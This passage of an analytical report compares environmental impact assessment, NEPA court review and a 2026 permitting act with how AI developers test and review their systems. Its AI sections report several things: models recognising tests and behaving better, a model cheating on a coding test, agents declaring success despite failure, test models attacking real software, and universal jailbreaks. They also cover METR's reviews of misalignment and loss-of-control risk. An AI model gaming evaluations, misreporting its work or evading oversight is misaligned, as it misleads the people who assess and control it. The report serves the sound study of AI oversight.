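Some proponents do report serious harm. BC Hydro, a public power company in British Columbia, wrote the impact statement for its own Site C dam. In 2013 the company predicted that the dam would significantly harm fish, wildlife, plant communities and Indigenous people's use of the land, even after mitigation. The federal and provincial governments approved the dam in 2014.

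BC Hydro could hardly have denied that flooding more than 80 kilometres of a river valley would do harm. A proponent also has less reason to hide harm when a bad result is unlikely to stop the project. In *Project justification and EIA*, Enríquez de Salamanca warns that assessment sometimes fails to stop harmful projects that have political support and only gives them an "environmental veneer". Consultants therefore face the strongest pressure to understate an effect when it could lead to refusal, an expensive redesign or another permit.

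### The same techniques in AI testing

Each of these techniques has a counterpart that the shopping agent's developer could use.

| Technique | Environmental example | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow study area | Springs outside the "core zone" | Counting harm to users but not to restaurants |
| Wrong season | Wells measured just after the monsoon | Testing in a quiet week instead of during the holiday sales |
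| Vague prediction | Community identity will improve | "The agent handles money responsibly" |
| Unproven mitigation | A promise to address objections | A confirmation step that nobody has tested |
| Averaging | Dust spread over a 10-kilometre circle | One error rate for every kind of task |
| Length | A finding on page 2,400 | The number of irreversible acts in an appendix |

An average rate could mislead people badly. Suppose 2 million of the agent's 200 million weekly actions are refund requests, and these account for 1,000 of its 2,000 unwanted acts. The rate for refunds is then 1 in 2,000, while the rate for everything else is 1 in 198,000. A developer that published only the overall rate of 1 in 100,000 would hide the task it most needs to fix.

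Testers can also miss what a model is able to do. They call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation", which can involve giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. Weak elicitation is like a bird survey in the wrong season, because the ability exists but does not appear during the test. Boyi Wei and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with only eight hours on one advanced chip could raise an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. A developer that tested only the original agent would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI avoided this mistake in August 2025 by training a copy of a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measuring the result, before it released the model for anyone to download.

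If a test looks artificial, a model may recognise it and behave better than it would in real use, so the results would understate the harm. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated test that it might be undergoing a test. Suppose the shopping agent recognises half of its test tasks and commits no unwanted acts in those. The developer would measure a rate of 1 in 200,000, half the true one, even though it had done nothing dishonest.

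Developers can also withhold results or publish them late. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's safety tests about three weeks later, too late to inform the decision to release it. Companies have good reason to keep some details private, such as instructions for an attack, but outsiders can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of its public risk report.

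Anthropic's four incidents happened partly because the company assumed that its test machines were offline. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models, Fable and Sol, tried to attack real open-source software, according to *rpd's shortform*, an online post that links to the institute's incident report. The software's maintainer rejected their changes. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have recorded no harm, although it was an outsider who prevented it.

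Safeguards against misuse can also fail. The institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it had tested. Such a jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Finding one had become much harder for some newer models, but developers could not yet assume that their safeguards would hold.

AI companies also publish bad news about their own products. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it advertised a record score on a coding test but acknowledged in the system card that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Like BC Hydro, OpenAI could disclose the problem and still go ahead.

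### Assessments that AI drafts

AI agents can already draft parts of an environmental impact statement. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues tested this in *DraftNEPABench*, a study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and OpenAI. Nineteen specialists chose 102 sections, mostly from published statements, and wrote instructions and a marking guide for each. Three agents received the instructions and source documents and drafted every section five times. AI models then graded the drafts from 1 to 5.

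The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 4.54 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy, where 3 means partly correct with some omissions and 4 means mostly correct. The gap is a problem because officials with little time may mistake clear writing for careful work. Human specialists gave Claude Code's drafts a higher overall score than the AI judges did, 4.10 against 3.75, but they saw only the best of the five drafts for each of 25 tasks.

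These agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably be more accurate. But the benchmark would still compare each draft with the section that people had already published, so an agent might get no credit for noticing harm missing from that section. Some agents found newer information online, and the AI judges marked them down for departing from the published text, although Acharya and colleagues had told the human specialists to accept newer information.

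OpenAI (2026) reported that agents could save specialists one to five hours on a subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. It also warned that models may not point out incomplete or outdated source material unless asked. An agent given the September bird count would probably write a good paragraph describing the marsh as nearly empty, without questioning the count.

Proponents are likely to use these tools too. Acharya and colleagues expect them to prepare more of their own statements, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) announced plans for search tools to help companies prepare permit documents. Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) predicts that when agencies can "generate unlimited bureaucratic text", private companies will gain more than the government.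 NEPA's page limits do not cover appendices, so a proponent could add thousands of pages of them at almost no cost.

The risk of overstatement is greater when an agent reports on its own work. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents attempt four research papers from start to finish, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failure. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating their experiments, and an experimental conference for AI-written papers accepted the fourth paper.

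Criticism does not always correct such reports. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents spent up to six days on two unpublished research questions. The original researchers rejected the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Another AI system had reviewed the drafts and repeatedly found serious problems, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. India's mining committee had treated the public's objections similarly.

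Suppose the shopping agent's developer stages 3,000 harmful payments to test the confirmation step, and asks an AI agent to write up the results. The agent writes that the step "stopped nearly all harmful payments". The test log shows that 60 got through, or 2%, 20 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the developer had decided to allow. A reviewer can catch this only if the report links the claim to the log. The developer should therefore publish the counts next to each conclusion and have someone who did not write the report recalculate them.

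AI could also help reviewers detect fraud. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's collection now holds more than 140,000 American documents. With a similar international collection, software could compare every new assessment with earlier ones. It would probably have found the copied description of a Russian river in the Ratnagiri report within minutes. It would be less useful against the September bird count, which is neither copied nor false, unless the reviewer asked it when the birds leave the marsh.

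## Outside review by commissions, the public and courts

Lawyers outside the government, not India's environment ministry, discovered that the Ratnagiri mine's assessment described a Russian forest. Outsiders can catch what a proponent hides or an overworked official misses, but how much this helps depends on what they are allowed to see and what they can make the authority do.

### The Dutch commission

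The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment has been a standing body of expert reviewers since the 1980s. The government appoints its chair, but the Commission works independently of the ministries and has no say in whether a project goes ahead. For each case it forms a small working group from a large pool of outside specialists, excluding anyone with a stake in the project. For the invented road, the group might consist of a hydrologist, a traffic engineer and an ecologist who knows wading birds.

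The group reads the whole report and often visits the site. It then advises the authority on whether the report is accurate and complete enough to support a decision. For example, an ecologist in the group would probably ask why a consultant had counted birds in September. The Commission publishes the advice, so the authority can't keep a critical review secret.

The authority doesn't have to follow the advice. But if it approves the road after the Commission has found that essential information is missing, it will have to defend that choice, and opponents can quote the advice in court. Having the proponent supply the missing information is usually easier. The authority also pays the Commission's fee, so a proponent can't punish a critical reviewer by hiring somebody else next time.

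The Commission regularly finds essential gaps in reports, and the information added in response is good evidence that its reviews improve them. It is weaker evidence that the reviews protect marshes, because the department could add a proper bird count and still build the same road. Since January 2024, Dutch law has required the Commission's review only for plans and programmes. For a single project, the authority decides whether to request a review, and an authority that expects criticism may choose not to.

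### Review by another part of government

In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review other agencies' environmental impact statements and publish its comments. Until 2018 the EPA also graded the drafts. In July 2010 it gave its lowest grade for information to the State Department's draft on Keystone XL, a pipeline meant to carry Canadian crude oil into the United States. The State Department published a supplementary draft the following April, and the EPA objected to that too.

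The EPA can't block a project. If it finds one environmentally unsatisfactory, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, which can make recommendations but can't overrule the agency responsible for the project. Agencies made only about 30 referrals in NEPA's first fifty years. The threat of a referral may have settled most disputes, or the EPA may have rarely wanted a public fight with a department that answered to the same President.

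European law leaves the choice of reviewer to each country, and the directive does not define the "competent experts" it requires. The EU's Court of Justice has been more specific about conflicts of interest. In *Seaport* (2011), a case under the related directive on plans and programmes, Northern Ireland's environment department had drawn up development plans and was also the body planners legally had to consult. The court held that one authority could fill both roles if the unit giving the advice had real autonomy, including its own staff and resources. By that standard, an AI developer's testers would need a budget that the launch manager could not cut.

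### Comments and answers

Under the 1978 regulations, US agencies published a draft impact statement and gave the public at least 45 days to comment. The agency had to respond to comments in the final statement by changing the project, studying another alternative, correcting its analysis or explaining why the comment did not justify a change.

A court could enforce this duty. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Forest Service* (2003), the Forest Service had written new rules for logging in the Southwest on the theory that the northern goshawk, a bird of prey, can live in many kinds of forest. Other scientists had told the agency that the bird prefers mature forest with a closed canopy. An appeals court ruled against the Forest Service because its final environmental impact statement did not disclose and discuss these scientists' view.

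Commenters see only what the agency publishes, and they can require the agency to respond but not to change its decision. Their advantage is local knowledge. For example, a birdwatcher who lives beside a marsh can tell the agency that the bird colony there leaves in August, which a consultant from another state may not know.

Agencies no longer have a general duty to publish a draft, but the 2023 amendments to NEPA still require them to ask for comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement. At that stage the birdwatcher can describe the colony but can't object to the September count, because nobody has made it yet.

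The number of comments proves little. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI agents can now write a different comment for each invented person. Reviewers should therefore answer each new fact or argument once, however many people repeat it.

AI developers rarely publish draft assessments, and by the time a system card appears, comments can no longer affect the release. If the shopping agent's developer published its draft 30 days earlier, the restaurant association could send in its records of 900 unused tables while the developer could still change how the agent makes reservations.

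### What judges look for

The Atomic Energy Commission's early rules under NEPA required an environmental study to accompany each application for a nuclear power station. But the boards that decided the applications did not have to consider the study unless an outsider raised environmental issues. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the boards had to consider these issues even if no outsider raised them, and that judges would enforce the act's procedures strictly.

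Opponents bring these cases under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets people challenge federal decisions that harm them. A judge asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences, meaning that it gathered the relevant information, considered the objections and gave reasons that fit the evidence. The judge doesn't decide whether the project is a good idea, and usually accepts the agency's choice when competent experts disagree.

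Judges normally look only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. These include internal papers the public may never have seen. If a biologist in the transport department wrote an email warning that September was too late to count the birds, the email should be in the record, and a judge would want to know why the department ignored it.

The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80%. This doesn't mean that 80% of the studies were sound, because judges defer to agencies, opponents choose which cases to appeal, and an agency that expects to lose may settle or redo the study first.

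Lawsuits are also rare. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sue over about one NEPA decision in 450, which would mean roughly 220 lawsuits for every 100,000 decisions a year. But most decisions are categorical exclusions for routine work, so the risk of a lawsuit is much higher for a large road or pipeline.

Opponents can sometimes stop a project without going to court. Officials approved the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada, by relying on a review written for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reported that an Interior Department appeals board suspended the approval after finding that environmental groups were likely to prove a violation of NEPA.

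### Why cancelling a permit matters

Under the APA, a court is to "set aside" an unlawful agency action, a remedy lawyers call vacatur. In a NEPA case, this usually voids the permit, but the agency may issue the same permit again once it has corrected its study.

The threat of vacatur affects how carefully an agency works before anyone sues. Suppose a proper spring bird survey costs $200,000. If the department skips it, opponents will sue and have a 20% chance of winning. If losing means the court cancels the permit, causing a delay that costs $5 million, skipping the survey has an expected cost of $1 million. If the court can only order the department to do the survey, the expected cost is $40,000. A department that cared only about money would pay for the survey in the first case and skip it in the second.

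Delay also harms useful projects. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, lawsuits ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's decision, and most of them failed. ClearPath Action, a group that supports the new law, says in its summary, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), that the law aims to stop "years of lawsuits from killing projects that are already approved".

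Judges had already become cautious about cancelling permits. Since the 1990s, many have weighed how serious the agency's error was against how much disruption cancelling the permit would cause. After opponents of the James River power line won their appeal in 2019, a lower court left the permit in force while the Army Corps of Engineers wrote the missing impact statement, so the 17 towers stayed up.

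### The court provisions of the 2026 permitting act

The 2026 permitting act makes this caution a general rule. Section 1110, on judicial review, replaces much of the APA for NEPA cases.

Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, quotes the rule on remedies, which says the only thing a court may do about a violation is "to remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction". This means the court can send the study back to the agency for correction, but Bookbinder adds that the permit stays in force in the meantime.

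The evidence that each provision survived into the signed act varies:

| Subject | Earlier rule | Section 1110 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years in most cases | 150 days | News reports of the signed act |
| Issues | Any issue that somebody raised in comments | Only issues that the plaintiff raised | Bookbinder on the September bill; ENR and EPW Democrats confirm that the November text still required plaintiffs to have commented |
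| Deference | Substantial, under *Seven County* | The same standard, written into the statute | Bookbinder on the September bill |
| Remedy | A court could cancel the permit | The permit stands while the agency corrects its study | Bookbinder on the November text |

The 150-day limit on filing suit will probably matter least. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the old limit as five years, but the general federal statute allowed six. Even Bookbinder thinks 150 days is enough for anyone who has followed the review. Opponents will also start in an appeals court, where they need to file only a one-page petition at first. Highway projects have had a 150-day limit since 2012, so the limit would not change for the invented road.

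Skipping the lower court could shorten disputes, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* warned that it might not bring faster results.

The limit on issues could do more damage. Suppose a hydrologist from another state comments that the model of the embankment is wrong, while the marsh's neighbours comment only on the birds. The hydrologist can't sue, because the road does her no harm. Under the September bill, the neighbours couldn't sue over the model either, because they hadn't raised it. Previously they could have, because the hydrologist's comment had given the agency a chance to respond. The limit is harsher if the agency never publishes a draft, because opponents may have to raise an error before they can read the study that contains it.

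The November text spares projects whose comment periods had already ended when the act became law, according to ENR and EPW Democrats.

### Can anyone still enforce NEPA?

Bookbinder argued on October 30 that the bill would make NEPA "unenforceable". If a bad study doesn't put the project at risk, agencies have every reason to put in as little effort as possible. In November he made the same argument about the sponsors' amended text. He imagined a two-page impact statement finding that a coal power station would have no significant effects, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would even sue.

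The law firm Arnold & Porter disputed objections to the bill from 17 state attorneys general in a memorandum of November 27, which accompanied C2ES Action's letter to Congress, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026). The firm concluded that courts could mostly still grant the same relief under other permitting laws, and that NEPA was therefore "likely to endure as a meaningful component of the analysis" agencies use to defend their permits. C2ES Action paid for the memorandum and had supported the bill since its introduction.

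These conclusions are less opposed than they sound. Bookbinder asks whether a court can stop a project because of a bad environmental study, while Arnold & Porter asks whether agencies will still need a good one for other reasons. Agencies could keep writing studies that no court can enforce under NEPA itself.

Neither memorandum covers the act as signed. Arnold & Porter analysed the text the Senate passed on November 19, two weeks before President Trump signed the bill, H.R. 2347. Both houses have to pass identical wording, so any later change would have needed another Senate vote. The limit on remedies very probably became law. If so, Bookbinder is right about lawsuits that rely on NEPA alone.

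Some supporters thought that opponents could still get an injunction under the APA. Sankar, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice who has argued NEPA cases on both sides, replies that lawsuits to enforce NEPA have always been APA lawsuits, so the new limit applies to them. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* also explains that another statute can replace the APA's procedures. A court would probably agree with Sankar.

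Arnold & Porter's argument is strongest where another law sets a test that the project could fail. The road needs a Clean Water Act permit to fill the marsh, and the Army Corps would use much of the environmental study to justify that permit. But Bookbinder reports that the November text also restricted remedies for these permits, so that a court could order the Corps to correct one only if the defect presented an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment". Opponents of the road would have to persuade a judge that losing 12 pairs of birds meets that standard.

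The two sides also disagree about what happens after a court sends a study back. Sankar argues that a corrected study can't change anything because, with narrow exceptions, section 1401 of the bill stops agencies from altering permits they have issued. Arnold & Porter reads one exception broadly, as covering actions under "any applicable law or regulation". The November text also let agencies act against a permit because of environmental harm, according to ENR and EPW Democrats. If the new bird count were bad enough, the agency might have the power to change the road's permit. But it wouldn't have to, and the department might already have built the embankment.

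Bookbinder overstates how much the act changes the law, and partly concedes this in a footnote, which says courts had already become much more reluctant to cancel permits because agencies usually reach the same decision after correcting their studies. But courts still cancelled some permits, and an agency could not know in advance whether its own would be one of them. The act removes that uncertainty, which had given agencies a reason to be careful even when nobody sued.

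### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No court reviews an AI developer's risk assessment before release. The closest counterpart to the Dutch commission is METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic also asked to investigate its four incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which are models that pursue goals their developers do not want. According to its contents list, the report based this argument on separate claims, such as that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but that review could hardly count as independent because Claude is one of the products being assessed.

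METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

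METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited abilities kept the risk low, the conclusion will become less reliable as the models improve.

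This internal version contained the withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. A member of the public who read the published report carefully would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

METR saw much more for its next review, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from AI that speeds up AI research. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

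The public saw less of the evidence this time because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of it.

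Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, without which it would have nothing to evaluate.

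One of the four incidents shows how outside review can help even before the reviewer starts reading. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across further transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. METR's request prompted Anthropic to look, though it might have found the missing transcripts anyway.

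### METR's proposal for independent assessments

METR set out in October 2026 what it thinks such assessments should cover. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has three parts:

- alignment, including the developer's internal incidents and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse problems
- control, meaning whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
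- how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI abilities inside the company.

The concern about training also applies to the shopping agent. Suppose its developer finds that the agent makes false refund claims, and trains it on a test of refund requests until the claims stop. The agent may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. A reviewer can't tell which from the final score alone, but with access to the original incidents and the training records, they can at least design a new test that the agent hasn't encountered.

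An environmental impact assessment covers one project, but METR wants to assess a whole company at regular intervals. It has already tried this with several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without people's knowledge or permission. Assessing the whole company covers models that it uses internally and never releases. But a review every six months may miss a release in between, so it can't replace a study before each release.

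METR's reviewers have fewer settled methods than the Dutch commission's. A hydrologist can check a water-level forecast against standard practice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Calling such a review "verification" would overstate what reviewers can establish. Cotra concludes that companies should publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can dispute the judgement.

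### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can demand access that METR has to negotiate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require developers to provide documents and answer questions. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

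In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. An open letter urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers as well if necessary. It also objected that the most demanding duties still rest on the developers' own declarations, and called for the capacity to check those declarations.

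| Reviewer | What it can see | Who controls publication | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or remove passages | Nothing |
| METR, November reviews | The internal report and much other data | Anthropic could remove passages, and METR could say so | Nothing |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access like an employee's | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Nothing |
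| EU AI Office | Whatever it has the power to demand | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Answers, safety measures, withdrawal from the market and fines |

The AI Office has broad powers but has so far mostly asked questions. METR has read far more, and Anthropic could ignore its conclusions.

### When the evidence is secret

Secrecy has also prevented outside review in environmental law. In the late 1970s the US Navy built weapons stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and refused to say whether they would. Residents sued for an impact statement. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish one, because whether it planned to store nuclear weapons there was classified. The Navy might still have to write a statement for its own use, but the Court said that judges could not examine whether it had complied.

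Secrecy need not lead to the same result for AI developers, because a reviewer can read confidential material under an agreement not to disclose it. The reviewer, not the developer, then needs to choose which evidence to read. For example, the shopping agent's log contains 3,000 staged payments, 60 of which got past the confirmation step. If the reviewer picks 300 entries at random, the chance of missing every failure is about 0.2%. If the developer picks the 300, it can leave out all 60 failures without falsifying any entry.

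The reviewer also needs the right to publish a conclusion, including a statement that important evidence is missing. Suppose METR reviewed ten companies, found serious problems at three, and all three vetoed publication. The public would see only the seven favourable reviews, even though METR had been honest in every case. A right to report each veto would correct most of this bias.

Reviewers' access should last for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short because it dislikes a finding. Unlike the Dutch commission's reviewers, METR needs the goodwill of the developers it reviews to get its next case, as long as each company decides whether to give it access.

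An agreement with an outside reviewer only helps if the developer signs it. The AI Office could force some developers to open their records, but it might never notice a company that runs a small shopping agent on a rented model. The businesses that the agent depends on have more immediate power. For example, a payment company could refuse to process the agent's purchases until an outside reviewer had seen the log.

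## Monitoring and reassessment after approval

A payment company that inspected only the shopping agent's test log before launch would not know how the agent behaves six months later, after two updates and a million new users.

The invented road has the same problem. Its impact statement predicts that culverts will limit the loss to four pairs of birds. If nobody counts the birds after the road opens, the consultant can't find out whether the prediction was wrong, and will recommend the same culverts for the next marsh. After ten such roads, the consultant could cite ten studies that predicted success, even though nobody had checked any of them against a bird count.

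### Audits of past forecasts

A few researchers have checked forecasts against what happened. *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (Culhane, 1987) tested 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements. Few of the forecasts were plainly wrong, and effects that nobody had predicted were even rarer. But only 30% of the forecasts were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many passed the test mainly because they were vague.

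Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements avoided vague forecasts by using only testable, numerical ones. Buckley scored each forecast by the ratio between the predicted and actual effect, so one that was wrong by a factor of two scored 50%. The average score was 44%. Forecasts were less accurate on average where the harm turned out worse than predicted (33%) than where it was as predicted or milder (53%).

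A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents, but could check only 488 of them, or 56%. It rated 383 as accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions it could check but only 44% of the total. This result is hard to compare with Buckley's, which looks much worse, because the British audit sorted predictions into classes while Buckley measured the size of each error.

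All three audits depended on the records projects left behind, and Culhane devoted part of a chapter to the obstacle of poor record keeping. If careful proponents keep better records, the audits probably make forecasts look more accurate than they are.

Audits are most useful when they show why a forecast failed. *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* (Wood, 1999) proposed analysing how a method's errors vary across a site. If a noise model's predictions are accurate beside a road but always too low behind a hill, engineers can correct the model. Wood found little research of this kind. AASHTO's undated research proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, proposes studying which subjects assessors are most likely to get wrong and whether the mitigation they call for matches the project as built.

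### What monitors should check

Suppose the road has been open for five years. Monitors need to check whether the department built the culverts and keeps them clear, whether the culverts keep the marsh wet, and whether the colony lost only four pairs. The first check shows whether the mitigation was carried out, the second whether it works, and the third whether the forecast was accurate.

Checking the culverts, the birds and the water can give different results. The department might have built every culvert, but the water fell by 15 centimetres because the soil was denser than the engineers had assumed. Two wet summers might have hidden the damage, so that only four pairs of birds left. An inspector who looked at the culverts would report success, as would an ecologist who counted the birds. Only someone who measured the water would realise that the next dry summer could empty the marsh.

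Monitors also need a comparison. If the colony shrinks by 30% while the one in the neighbouring marsh shrinks by 25%, most of the loss probably has a shared cause, such as bad weather along the birds' migration route.

For the shopping agent, the developer would check whether the confirmation step is still on, whether users refuse harmful payments when asked to confirm them, and whether the number of unwanted acts matches the forecast of 2,000 a week. The last check is needed because unwanted emails could double even if the confirmation step worked perfectly.

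### Adaptive management

Adaptive management means treating a decision as provisional, monitoring the results and adjusting it according to a plan. The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues developed it in the 1970s for natural systems that nobody could predict well. The road's permit could require the department to add two culverts within six months if the water on one side of the embankment falls by more than 10 centimetres. If the water has not recovered a year later, the department would have to install a pump.

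Critics object that agencies use adaptive management to postpone hard decisions. An agency can approve a road now, promise to "monitor and adapt", and leave later officials to decide how much damage is too much, when the road is already built and thousands of drivers use it. Monitoring also costs money every year, and the agency has little reason to look for problems that would oblige it to spend more.

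US courts have accepted some plans to adjust environmental protections after approval and rejected others. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), a federal appeals court let the Bureau of Land Management approve more than 4,000 gas wells in Wyoming with mitigation that it could adjust as it learned more. But in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a case under the Endangered Species Act, a federal court in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish, from water pumps. A group of experts had to meet and recommend action if measurements reached certain levels, but nobody had to follow their advice.

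A plan with a fixed limit, a deadline and a required response addresses much of the criticism, because officials make the hard decision in advance. It still works badly for irreversible harm. If all the birds leave in one dry summer, a pump installed the next year may not bring them back.

### When new information reopens a study

NEPA has no provision for evidence that arrives after an agency has finished its impact statement. The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers was building the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon when opponents produced two new documents. A memorandum by state biologists suggested that the dam would harm fish more than expected, and a soil survey suggested that it would make the river muddier.

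The Court held that an agency must take a hard look at new information while it still has a major action to carry out. The agency must supplement its study if the information shows that the remaining work will significantly affect the environment in a way, or to an extent, not already considered. But it need not reopen the study for every new fact, or it would never finish. The Court told judges to defer to the agency's view of the evidence, and it upheld the Corps' decision not to write a supplement. The Corps never finished the dam, and in 2008 it cut a notch through the structure so that fish could pass.

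Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an agency does not have to update its environmental study once the action it studied is complete. The Bureau of Land Management had approved plans for managing federal land in Utah, and off-road driving there later increased. An environmental group wanted the Bureau to update its study. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to require this because the Bureau's action was approving the plans, which it had already done.

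Under these rulings, a hydrologist's discovery that the marsh drains faster than expected could reopen the road's study if federal work on the road still remained to be done. Once that work was finished, NEPA would not require a new study, even if all the birds had disappeared from the marsh.

Under the European directive, a change to the project can instead trigger a new assessment. A change or extension that meets a threshold in Annex I by itself always needs one. For other changes that may do significant harm, the authority decides whether one is needed. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium should have assessed a ten-year extension of the operation of two nuclear reactors at Doel, which involved about €700 million of work. But in *Brussels Hoofdstedelijk Gewest* (2011), it held that renewing an airport's operating permit was not a project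 if nobody altered the site.

The directive requires monitoring for some harmful projects, in proportion to each project's size and effects. Its preamble says that monitoring should make remedial action possible, but no article requires the authority to reopen the assessment when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Any such requirement has to come from national law or the permit.

### The 2026 act's limits on changing permits

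Section 1401 of the 2026 permitting act may make it harder for a US agency to act, even when monitoring reveals serious damage. Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) explains that the section is meant to stop presidents from obstructing projects they dislike. President Trump had tried to obstruct wind farms. According to Farber's *Blowing in the Wind* (2026), the Trump administration was trying in October, for a second time, to withdraw the permit of a $5 billion offshore wind project that was already operating.

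Joule Post reports that the House voted on December 1, only two days before the President signed the bill, so the Senate's November text is almost certainly the law.

The November amendment's rule, whose opening Bookbinder quotes, bars federal agencies from taking any new action that would revoke, suspend, reopen or "materially alter" a permit in effect on or after November 6, 2026. According to the Arnold & Porter memorandum that C2ES Action published, agencies also may not interfere with a project's construction or its operation "at normal capacity". The rule covers projects with non-federal sponsors, so it would apply to the state's road.

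Agencies may still act in some circumstances:

- A court decision requires it.
- The case involves fraud or a violation of law. Jaramillo (2026), in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*, lists these exceptions in the bill as introduced, and the Senate Democrats' summary of later changes does not mention their removal.
- The project threatens harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". ENR and EPW Democrats confirm that this now includes harm to human health and the environment. The response must be narrowly tailored to the threat.
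- The agency acts under "any applicable law or regulation".

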